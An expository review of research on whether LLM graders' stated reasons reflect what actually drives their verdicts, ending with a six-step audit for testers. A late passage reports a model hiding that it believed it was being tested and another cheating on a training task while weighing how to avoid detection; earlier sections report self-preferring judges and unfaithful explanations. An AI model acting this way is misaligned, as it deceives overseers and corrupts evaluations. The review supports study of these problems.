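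*Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026) compared how often models' stated reasons mentioned each attribute of a hotel with how much that attribute influenced their recommendations. The rank correlation between the two ranged from 0.59 to 0.85 across models. But a hotel's position in the list had 4.1% of the total influence and appeared in at most 0.7% of reasons. One model also mentioned the hotel's brand in 55% of its reasons, although brand had only about 2% of the influence. Overall, the models' reasons reflected the ordinary attributes fairly well but rarely mentioned position, which the shoppers choosing stockings also left out.

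### Explanations that help predict other answers

Mayne, Kang and colleagues tested models' explanations of their decisions without asking for weights. They gave 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, short profiles and asked for a yes-or-no judgement, such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee would soon resign. Five models, some of them among the 18, then predicted each model's answer on a similar profile, with and without seeing that model's explanation of its first answer.

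Explanations from each of the 18 models raised the predictors' accuracy, by 4 to 11 percentage points. This was 11% to 37% of the possible improvement, a share called the gain. Randomness in the models' answers accounts for only part of why the gains were below 100%. For Qwen3-32B, a predictor that always knew the model's most likely answer would have had a gain of 78%, compared with 36% from the model's explanations.

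Some explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer, and the researchers call these highly misleading. This happened in 15% of cases for the smallest Qwen model, 13% for the smallest Gemma model, and about 6% to 9% even for the frontier models.

One of these cases was a moral dilemma about a self-driving car that would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and it would "follow the principle of not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the genders, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve into the men. A reader who believed the stated principle would have expected it to continue straight again. Each model answered each question only once, so chance could explain a single reversal, but Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

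When the models predicted people's incomes, changes in education and occupation made a misleading explanation more likely, while changes in sex, race and age made little difference. The models seem to have had trouble describing how they used some ordinary, relevant facts, so the results don't support the conclusion that misleading explanations mostly hide social bias. The gain varied by subject, from 6% on the moral dilemmas to 43% on diabetes.

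Mayne, Kang and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer, and these substitutes were nearly as useful. For GPT-5 models, the gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with the substitutes. For Gemma 3 models, it was 35.0% and 33.2%. Across five model families, the substitutes provided 88% to 95% of the gain. Most of what a reader learns from an explanation is therefore what any capable model would say to support that answer.

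The remaining 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points are evidence that a model's explanation contains something specific to that model. But the outside models were a weak comparison, because they were justifying their own answers and had seen none of the other model's decisions. An outside model that had seen those decisions might have done just as well.

### General self-descriptions

A model may give a useful account of one decision and still be wrong about its habits. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, gave 25 models a questionnaire about how they tend to behave, such as whether they add disclaimers or refuse ambiguous requests. The models rated 240 statements on a five-point scale and chose one of four options in each of 60 short scenarios. Each model answered every item 30 times. The ratings of the statements were very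 consistent and sorted into five traits: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. Contreras then collected 2,500 replies from the same models to ordinary requests. Three model judges rated all the replies, and 151 people rated a sample of 300.

The people and the judges broadly agreed about how the models behaved, with an average correlation of 0.51. The models' self-ratings had an average correlation of only 0.09 with the people's ratings (95% interval −0.07 to 0.18). For guardedness, the trait that people rated most reliably, the correlation was −0.14. Llama 4 Maverick's self-rating was slightly less guarded than the average model's, while people rated it as far more guarded than average.

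Verbosity had the highest correlation, at 0.40, but with only 25 models the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.70. The models' ratings of their own verbosity also correlated only weakly (0.12) with the number of words they wrote.

This is compatible with the better results from Plunkett and colleagues and from Mayne, Kang and colleagues. Those studies asked models about a particular decision, whereas Contreras asked about general tendencies without giving a specific case. Contreras also compared models with each other, so the correlation would be low if each model knew its own habits but used the five-point scale differently from the others. The models' answers also depended heavily on the format. Ranking the models by their answers to the scenarios gave an order unrelated to the one from their answers to statements about the same tendencies (correlation −0.07).

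The question "Do you favour longer answers?" is much more like an item on this questionnaire than like the task about Macbeth's condos. A tester also shouldn't ask another model whether the grader's answer sounds right. Self-ratings of responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with the model judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. The difference was barely significant in a single test, but it suggests that models may share a flattering view of how assistants behave.

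### Learning the weights or learning a description

Accurate reports about planted weights don't show how the models produced those reports. Training on Macbeth's choices could have separately taught a model to pick small condos for Macbeth and to say that Macbeth likes small condos. Its report would be true, but it wouldn't come from whatever drives the choices. Two of the same researchers call this problem "causal bypassing" in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, and Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that it could explain their results.

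A new rubric or an unfamiliar kind of essay can change a grader's verdicts. A report that draws on the same information as the verdicts should then change too, while a memorised description such as "I favour concise answers" will stay the same.

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked for this shared information in open models. They repeated the training on planted weights with Qwen3 models of five sizes. All five learned to choose well, but only the largest, with 32 billion parameters, began to report its weights. The reports of two of the smaller models correlated negatively with their choices, and the researchers can't explain why.

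A tuned version of the largest model made accurate choices long before it could accurately report the weights behind them. After 1,000 training steps, its fitted weights correlated with the planted ones at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its fitted weights at only 0.25. By step 3,000, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, although the model had not been trained to report its weights. A grader that judges well may therefore be unable to describe how it judges.

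A language model processes text through a series of layers, and Atkinson and colleagues found that the planted preferences had moved to earlier layers by the time the reports became accurate. They suspect that the information has to be available early enough for the parts of the model that put things into words to use it. When they forced the preferences into early layers by training only the first 10, 15 or 20 of the 40 layers of a 14-billion-parameter model, its reports became markedly more accurate.

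Atkinson and colleagues also trained 32 pairs of small add-ons, each pair for one new character, on top of the early and late versions of the large model. For each add-on, they estimated how much every part contributed to choosing and to reporting, then measured the similarity between the two patterns. It averaged 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones, which suggests that accurate reports and choices use some of the same mechanisms. But all the accurate reporters were built on the later version, so other effects of longer training may have contributed. The two groups' scores also overlapped, so the method can't show whether an individual model reports accurately. Atkinson and colleagues point out that an accurate reporter with low similarity might be a "correct confabulator", a model whose true reports don't come from its decision process.

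*Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's reports keep up with changes in its behaviour. Qwen3-8B was trained to report how its answer would change without a particular cue. In one task, the model judged whether the writer of a Reddit post had behaved badly, and the cue was an instruction presenting the story in the first or third person. The target explanations in the training data described the model's original behaviour, which drifted somewhat during training. On new posts where the old and new behaviour differed, the model's explanations matched the new behaviour 82% of the time, whereas a model that had only memorised the training answers would have described the old behaviour. Explanations matched the new behaviour 79% of the time for hints in multiple-choice questions and 63% for refusals.

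The effect appeared only when the training also penalised the model for drifting far from its original behaviour. Without this penalty, the explanations fitted the old behaviour better than the new.

### Do models know more about themselves than outsiders do?

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model can predict its own outputs better than another model can, but not whether it can report its reasons. The researchers asked models questions such as "What would be the second character of your response?" about prompts the models hadn't answered. Untrained models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. The researchers then trained one model on facts about its own behaviour and a second model on the same facts about the first. On new tasks, Llama 3.1 70B's predictions of its own behaviour were 17 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4o's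 predictions of Llama's behaviour, although GPT-4o was generally the stronger model. The advantage didn't extend to long outputs such as stories.

This was a demanding control because the other model had thousands of examples of the first model's behaviour. But a model could pass it by silently working out its response and reporting its second character. A grader with this ability could predict which answer it would pick and still be unable to report why.

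A model's advantage in predicting itself may also depend on which outsider it is compared with. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) argues that differences in training may make each of two models better at predicting itself, even without introspection. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), the critics found that models predict similar models better, and that a model's advantage in predicting itself was no larger than this similarity would produce. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that models explained themselves better than outsiders did, even when the outsiders were more capable, and that outsiders did better the more they resembled the model they were explaining.

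In the experiment with planted weights, the outsiders were the original models, which had never seen the agents' choices. An outsider who read Macbeth's 50 training choices could have estimated his weights by regression. The experiment therefore shows that models can report what they learned from examples, but not that they have privileged access to it.

### From planted weights to a grader's preferences

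The planted weights were unusually easy to report. There were five for each agent, the question named all five attributes, and the rule was a simple sum. A grader's preference for longer answers is harder to report. Length isn't usually on the list of criteria, so the grader has to identify it without being prompted. Length is also a property of the whole text rather than a labelled number in the prompt, and it overlaps with detail and completeness. The preference may not be linear either. A grader might reward extra length in a two-line answer and penalise it in a two-page one, in which case no single weight would be correct.

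The models also gave these reports in response to a direct request for numbers. Plunkett and colleagues stress that they tested what models can report, while studies of hints test what models mention unprompted. A grader might be able to estimate how much weight it gives to length when asked, even if it never mentions length in a rationale.

A tester could plant a preference in a copy of the grader by training it on verdicts that favour answers containing a table, without stating the rule, and then ask the copy what it rewards. If the copy now prefers tables but doesn't name them, the tester has little reason to expect the original to name preferences it acquired in a similar way. If the copy does name them, that is weaker evidence that the original can report its own preferences, because the training could have taught the copy the description along with the preference.

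### An observer control for a grader

A grader's reported weights need to be compared with other judges' weights as well as its own, because different judges' weights are similar. Their average correlation was about 0.61 in the study by Cao and colleagues. If a grader's report has a correlation of 0.6 with its own fitted weights, a perfect description of another judge's weights would, on average, have done just as well.

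The grader's report of its weights can be compared with estimates from three outsiders. The first is a similar model that receives the same rubric and the same question about the grader's weights. The second is a model that also receives a few hundred of the grader's verdicts, and the third is a regression on those verdicts. Suppose the grader's report correlates at 0.70 with its true weights, as estimated from a separate and much larger set of verdicts, while the outsiders' estimates correlate at 0.55, 0.72 and 0.80 respectively. The report would then contain more than common beliefs about good grading, but anyone with the few hundred verdicts could estimate the weights at least as well without it.

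*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examined an experiment in which models predicted labels calculated from their own internal states. A basic classifier that saw only the input text matched or beat the models, so their success was not evidence that they had introspected.

To separate self-knowledge from general ability, the tester can have two graders each report both their own weights and the other's. If grader A is better at this kind of question, it will describe both graders more accurately. If both graders have self-knowledge, each should describe itself more accurately than the other describes it. The two should be as similar as possible, ideally from the same family, so that neither fails to describe the other merely because it is a different kind of model. The same comparison is possible within a single model. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection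 in AI* (2025) had models judge whether a sentence came from a low or high temperature setting, and compared a model's judgment of a sentence it had just written with its judgment when it saw only the prompt and the sentence.

The features should include some that graders weight differently, such as formatting and empathy, because any outsider will guess that correctness counts. There should also be more than a few features, because correlations across only a handful are unreliable.

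Finally, the tester can change the grader's instructions to shift its verdicts without stating the new weights, for example by adding graded examples that favour short answers. The outsider should see the same examples. If the verdicts shift more than the examples would suggest, and only the grader's own report shifts with them, the report reflects something the outsider can't infer from the prompt.

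## Procedures that bring stated reasons and verdicts closer together

When a grader's stated reasons don't match what influences its verdicts, its developer can change the procedure so that the verdict has to be based on the stated reasons. The developer can also train the grader to give better reasons, or examine the model's internals to find the reasons instead of asking for them.

### Writing down the evidence before the verdict

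A grader that has already picked a winner can write notes that justify its choice. One remedy is to have it write the notes first and then score the answers from the notes alone. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple tested this in *Faithful or Fabricated?* with a new dataset of 1,000 summaries and five small open models as judges. In most of the experiments, the same language model had written both summaries in a pair as paraphrases of each other, so they differed little in quality. Two people checked 100 pairs, and one called 94 of them ties while the other called 92 ties.

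Each judge made 1,000 comparisons under each of the first four conditions below, and the fifth tested whether it would revise its verdict:

- Blind: the summaries had no labels.
- Truth: summary 1 had the label "LLM" and summary 2 had "TradML", for traditional machine learning.
- Flip: the two labels changed places.
- Placebo: the summaries had official-looking badges that meant nothing.
- Reveal-after: the judge decided with the flipped labels, then saw the original ones.

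The researchers measured the shift in ranking by how much more often a judge picked the summary the label favoured than it did in the blind condition. For the shift in rationales, they looked at cases where the verdict stayed the same and measured how much the explanation's wording changed and whether it moved towards the label.

They compared three procedures. In plain judging, the judge gave a verdict and a short explanation. With structured criteria, the prompt also told it to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. With locked evidence, the judge wrote notes on those four criteria, quoting the texts, without naming a winner. It then scored each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion using only the notes, and the totals decided the verdict.

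The table gives the share of comparisons in which each judge picked summary 1, first with no labels and then with summary 1 labeled "LLM".

| Judge | Plain judging | Structured criteria | Locked evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 54% → 100% | 10% → 68% | 3% → 4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47% → 86% | 11% → 66% | 4% → 4% |
| Mistral-7B | 55% → 100% | 21% → 92% | 9% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46% → 75% | 17% → 87% | 6% → 7% |
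| Zephyr-7B | 51% → 100% | 14% → 81% | 5% → 5% |

The figures for locked evidence are low because those judges called a tie 82% to 94% of the time, with or without the labels. For these pairs, a tie was usually the right answer. But a judge that always called a tie would have done even better on this test, so the result doesn't show that locked judges can recognise when one summary is better.

The researchers conclude that structured criteria made judges more susceptible to labels than plain judging. Part of that difference comes from where the judges started. Plain judges never called a tie and started near 50%, so their share could rise by only about 50 points, and three of them reached the maximum. Judges with structured criteria called most unlabelled pairs ties, so they started much lower and had more room to rise. Still, the labels turned most of those ties into preferences, so the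 list of criteria offered little protection against them.

The flip condition is hard to interpret. Under plain judging and structured criteria, all five judges again moved towards summary 1, although the labels had supposedly been swapped. The main text describes this as resistance to a misleading label, while the appendix describes it as obedience to one. Perhaps any pair of labels pushed these judges towards summary 1. In the reveal-after condition, judges changed their verdicts 76% to 85% of the time under plain judging, 76% to 82% under structured criteria and 5% to 22% under locked evidence. In some of those cases, the judges may have been deferring to a correction.

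The best evidence about rationales comes from a separate test, in which the researchers padded one summary with redundant text.

| Effect of padding (range across judges) | Plain judging | Structured criteria | Locked evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in choices of the padded summary | 4–11 points | 9–14 points | 0–2 points |
| Change in the explanation when the verdict stayed the same (0 to 1) | 0.14–0.18 | 0.22–0.28 | 0.08–0.11 |
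| Explanations that echoed the padding | 30–55% | 48–70% | 15–26% |

Rewriting a summary in a more confident tone had similar effects. Locking the evidence reduced the influence of both cues, though some explanations still echoed them. The study gives no margins of error, and all five judges are old models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

### What a judge loses when it sees only its notes

*Evidence Lock Before Commitment* (Singh, 2026) tested a similar procedure on pairs of answers where people had preferred one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 made 24,000 judgements on 1,500 pairs from three datasets. When the judges identified criteria and evidence and then gave a verdict in the same request, they agreed with people 76.0% and 75.6% of the time, about the same as with ordinary judging. When they gave the verdict in a second request that contained only the notes from the first, agreement fell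 to 71.7% and 70.0%.

The locked judges were also more sensitive to position. Swapping the two answers changed Claude's verdict in 18.9% of pairs, compared with 10.9% under ordinary judging. For GPT-5, the figures were 15.9% and 8.3%. Having the judges write notes on each answer without seeing the other didn't solve the problem and lowered agreement further, to 67.3% and 69.2%.

The rationales got slightly worse too. In an exploratory analysis, a language model checked whether Claude's explanations named the criterion that had decided people's verdicts. They did 73.4% of the time under ordinary judging and 65.2% with locked evidence. Singh suggests that notes leave out distinctions and compress trade-offs, and that a judge without the original answers can't recover what is missing. The experiment can't confirm this, because locking also added a request and separated the two stages.

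These results don't contradict those of Tapwal and colleagues, since Singh didn't test labels or padding. A judge can become less sensitive to cues and also worse at finding the better answer. Developers should therefore have the grader write its evidence first but keep the original answers available to it, as Singh recommends. They can simply delete author labels from the input.

A judge that can see the answers can ignore its own notes. The developer should therefore edit the notes, as Terentowicz and colleagues did, and check whether the verdict changes. Quoted evidence is still useful because a person can look it up. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) combines quoted evidence with a fixed interpretation of the rubric and a final adjustment to match human scoring, and removing any of the three made the system perform worse.

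### Computing the score from separate criteria

A developer can also compute the overall verdict outside the grader, much as Cao and colleagues did. The grader decides only whether an answer meets each criterion, and a program adds up the results with fixed weights. The developer then knows how much accuracy counts without having to ask the grader or estimate it from verdicts.

Even when a rubric's weights are known, they may not be sensible. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about the capital of France. One answer correctly says Paris, and the other is wrong but has a heading and a friendly closing. If the rubric has one criterion for each of these features, all with equal weight, the wrong answer scores two-thirds and the correct one scores one-third. Overlapping criteria cause a similar problem, because an answer can get credit several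 times for one good point.

Their remedy is to ask a language model which of two criteria matters more for the question, and to repeat this for every pair of criteria in both orders. If both replies favour criterion i over criterion j, the entry aᵢⱼ in a table of comparisons is a fixed ratio α and aⱼᵢ is 1/α. If the replies disagree or favour neither, both entries are 1. The weights w are the solution of

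Aw = λw

where A is the table, λ is its largest eigenvalue, and the weights add up to 1. Suppose α is 3 and the model puts correctness above both the heading and the closing, which it considers equally important. The weights are then 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the correct answer wins by 0.6 to 0.4. If the comparisons contradict each other too much, for instance by going round in a circle, the model makes them again with its earlier reasons in view. On six benchmarks of human or reference preferences, Yang and colleagues report that this chose the better answer more often than equal weights did.

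A program applies the model's stated priorities, so they become the weights actually used. The priorities may still be poor, but a developer can read and change them.

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, warns that a weighted sum also gives false credit when one criterion makes sense only if another is met. For example, a medical answer could earn points for the correct dose of the wrong drug.

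### How an unstated preference gets into the criterion scores

Fixed weights control how the criterion scores combine, but not how the grader assigns each score. In an invented example, a program gives accuracy a weight of 0.5, structure 0.3 and clarity 0.2. Adding the label "written by an expert" raises the share of answers that pass on accuracy from 60% to 72%, and on clarity from 70% to 75%. The average score rises by 0.5 × 0.12 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.07, although the label has no weight in the formula.

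Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found this kind of leak with twelve judges. They used criteria that a program could check, such as whether a text contained commas or whether code passed a test. For outputs that failed a criterion, they compared how often a judge wrongly passed its own with how often it wrongly passed those of unrelated models.

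On the coding tests, most judges were significantly more lenient towards themselves. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to pass its own failures, although 97% of its verdicts overall were correct. On instructions such as avoiding commas, the effect was much smaller and was statistically significant for only two judges. A model may pass its own faulty code because it misreads the problem the same way when writing and when judging, which wouldn't be favouritism in the ordinary sense. Either way, the score depends on who wrote the code, and a reader couldn't tell that from the rubric.

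The bias also affects HealthBench, a medical benchmark with fixed weights that the judge never sees. There, the bias distorted models' overall scores by up to 10 points, and GPT-5 overrated itself by about 4 points compared with a panel of judges. Criteria about communication and emergency referrals were more vulnerable than those about accuracy. In the tests of simple instructions, a majority vote of five judges from different model families reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

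Developers also have to decide whether the grader should assess each criterion in a separate request. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) does this in its main experiments to avoid the halo effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* found that effect to be about as strong in language models as in one group of trained human raters, while another group showed almost none. However, Pombal and colleagues found slightly more self-preference when judges saw one criterion at a time, perhaps because a narrow question makes a failure easier to excuse. Separate requests are a reasonable default, but developers should still run the perturbation tests on each criterion score as well as the total. If the total is computed from the criterion scores, those tests also show which scores the cue changed.

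### Training judges on their reasons

Training usually rewards a judge only for picking the answer that people preferred. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues also rewarded it for giving the reasons people gave. They split human explanations into short, specific points, such as "Response A omits the product name". The judge listed its own reasons before its verdict, and another language model matched the two lists one to one. The reward was

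R = R_rationale × R_outcome

where R_outcome is 1 for the correct verdict and 0 otherwise. R_rationale is higher when more of the human points appear and when they come early in the judge's list. If people gave four points and the judge's first and third reasons match two of them, R_rationale is (1/1 + 2/3)/4, or about 0.42. If the matches come third and fourth, it falls to about 0.21. A judge with excellent reasons and the wrong verdict gets nothing.

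The researchers trained two Qwen3 models this way and compared them with copies trained on verdicts alone. The larger model was more accurate than its verdict-only copy on RM-Bench, which tests whether judges notice subtle differences (87.1% vs. 84.9%), and on JudgeBench, which tests harder reasoning (82.0% vs. 75.7%). Another model trained with the larger model as its judge scored 69.1% on creative writing, compared with 62.0% for one trained with the verdict-only copy.

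The training also changed the judge's reasons, which had covered 25% of the human points beforehand. Training on verdicts alone lowered this coverage to 21%, while the combined reward raised it to 37%. The share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62% under verdict-only training and fell to almost zero under the combined reward. Verdict-only training can therefore make a judge's explanations worse while its verdicts improve. The gain in coverage was much smaller on creative writing judged by a different group of people, from 23.9% to 25.3%.

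Rewarding reasons alone failed because the model learned to write good reasons and then give verdicts that didn't follow from them. The combined reward also requires a correct verdict, so good reasons alone no longer earn it. But it doesn't require the verdict to depend on the reasons. A judge could learn to list the flaws people mention and still choose the longer answer, if the longer answer is usually correct. The coverage figures measure agreement with people's reasons, so they can't rule this out. Training a model to report its own measured weights, as Plunkett and colleagues did, comes closer to rewarding faithfulness.

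### Reading a grader's internal activity

Researchers with access to a model's activations can try to read its reasons from them. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to turn an activation into a written description and another to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the original activation.

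The tool has found things that models left out of their replies. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, it revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The researchers checked the audit's findings with independent methods. Anthropic also describes a case where Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task while internally considering how to avoid detection.

These checks are necessary because the training doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions. A language model also writes the descriptions, so they can be fluent but wrong. Even a correct description shows only what the model represented. A grader may represent that answer A is longer without this affecting its verdict. To find out whether length matters, a tester would still have to change the length or the activation and see whether the verdict changes. The published cases also concern how a model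 behaves during tasks and tests, and don't measure how much a grader rewards length.

Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text may become more important as written reasoning becomes less informative. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic already runs monitors based on these tools, but Lindsey says they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. For a grader, the tools are best used to suggest features to test. Customers who can reach a model only through a company's interface generally can't use them.

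### An audit in six steps

None of these procedures removes the need to test the grader. A tester can combine them with the methods described earlier, in the following order.

1. Ask openly. Before the grader has seen any answers, ask what it rewards and how much each feature counts. After it has judged a sample, ask which features, if any, affected each verdict. Use several wordings in separate conversations, and put the same questions to another model with the same rubric.
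2. Turn each reply into a prediction that could fail. "I value clear structure" becomes "Shuffling the paragraphs will make the grader at least 5 percentage points less likely to pick this answer." Set the minimum effect before running the test.
3. Add features that the grader didn't name. Position, length, formatting, author labels and the layout of the rubric belong on almost every list. If the grader assesses outputs from its own model family, add authorship. Past verdicts can supply more candidates, especially those where people disagreed with the grader.
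4. Change one feature at a time. Use matched pairs, both orders, reruns of the unedited answers and placebo edits. If about 20% of verdicts differ between the two versions, 300 pairs give a margin of error of roughly 5 percentage points either way.
5. Compare what the grader named with what moved its verdicts. Correct the procedure where they differ, by removing a cue or computing the score from separate criteria, and then run the same pairs again to check that the correction worked.
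6. Repeat the audit after any change to the model, the prompt, the rubric or the kind of answers. Keep the matched pairs as a standing test and run them on a schedule too, because a company can update a hosted model without changing its name, as Singh notes.

### When asking is enough

Simply asking a grader for its reason is enough when the reader can check the reason against the answer and doesn't need to know whether it caused the verdict. If a grader says that an advert exceeds 100 characters, the writer can count them and shorten it. Asking is also enough for collecting ideas to test or noticing that a grader has misread the rubric, as with the judge that marked down reasonable inferences about teachers' remarks. A false explanation in any of these cases wastes only a little time.

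Questioning a grader isn't enough when someone will act on a claim about what caused its verdicts, for example by telling authors what will raise their scores, training a model on the verdicts, or publishing a ranking that depends on them. It also isn't enough to support an assurance that something had no influence. A grader's statement that it ignored the author's name is almost no evidence that it did, but swapping the names on a few hundred answers would test the claim directly.
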